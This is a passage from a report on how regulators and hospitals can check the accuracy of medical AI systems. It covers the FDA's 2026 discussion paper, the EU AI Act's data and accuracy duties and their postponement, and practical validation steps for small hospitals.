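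In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It raises the question of how a manufacturer should monitor an underlying model owned by another company. The paper lists silent trials, which it calls "shadow deployment", as one possible kind of clinical evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no requirements.

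The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding law. For systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the maker intends the system to be used. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, which the maker must state in the instructions. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of hospitals for a test.

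These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A speech recogniser that only takes requests for directions probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

### Whether every hospital should run its own test

De Vries and colleagues argue that users should check a system's accuracy and threshold in each new clinical setting before relying on it. In the study's accepted manuscript, they report that adjusting the threshold cut the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. The London trial supports their argument because, after the adjustment, the same system recalled 6.7% of women at one service and 10.0% at the other, while the human readers recalled 4.7% at both.

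The main objection to requiring a full test at every site is that small hospitals may have too few scans and too little staff time. A hospital with 1,000 scans a year has only about 20 urgent cases, so it would take 16 months to collect the 27 in the example, and four years to collect 4,000 images for a drift test. It may also have no specialist with time to label them. Under such a requirement, some small hospitals would have to do without a system that could help their patients. Kelly and colleagues' study of old mammograms gives this objection some support, because the system's accuracy held up at all five services.

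A small hospital could still detect a failure like the one on the Spectralis with very few scans. At an error rate of 46.6%, 20 labelled scans would contain about nine errors, compared with about one at 5.5%. To detect the smaller loss of sensitivity in the example, hospitals with the same scanner, software version and settings would need to pool their results. The maker is in the best position to organise and pay for this, since it sells to all of them.

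Existing quality checks can also detect changes in image processing. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a medical physics service that tests mammography machines about every six months with a phantom, a plastic object containing shapes that resemble breast tissue. Comparing phantom images from before and after an update can reveal such a change before any patient's scan reaches the model. The processing may treat the phantom differently from real tissue, so matching images don't prove that the system still works.

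A reasonable minimum for a small hospital is to block unlisted scanners and software versions, run the system for a few weeks without showing clinicians its results, label a few dozen scans, and send the system's results to a shared test. These steps wouldn't show whether the system misses 5% or 10% of urgent cases, so staff would still have to look at the scans it clears.
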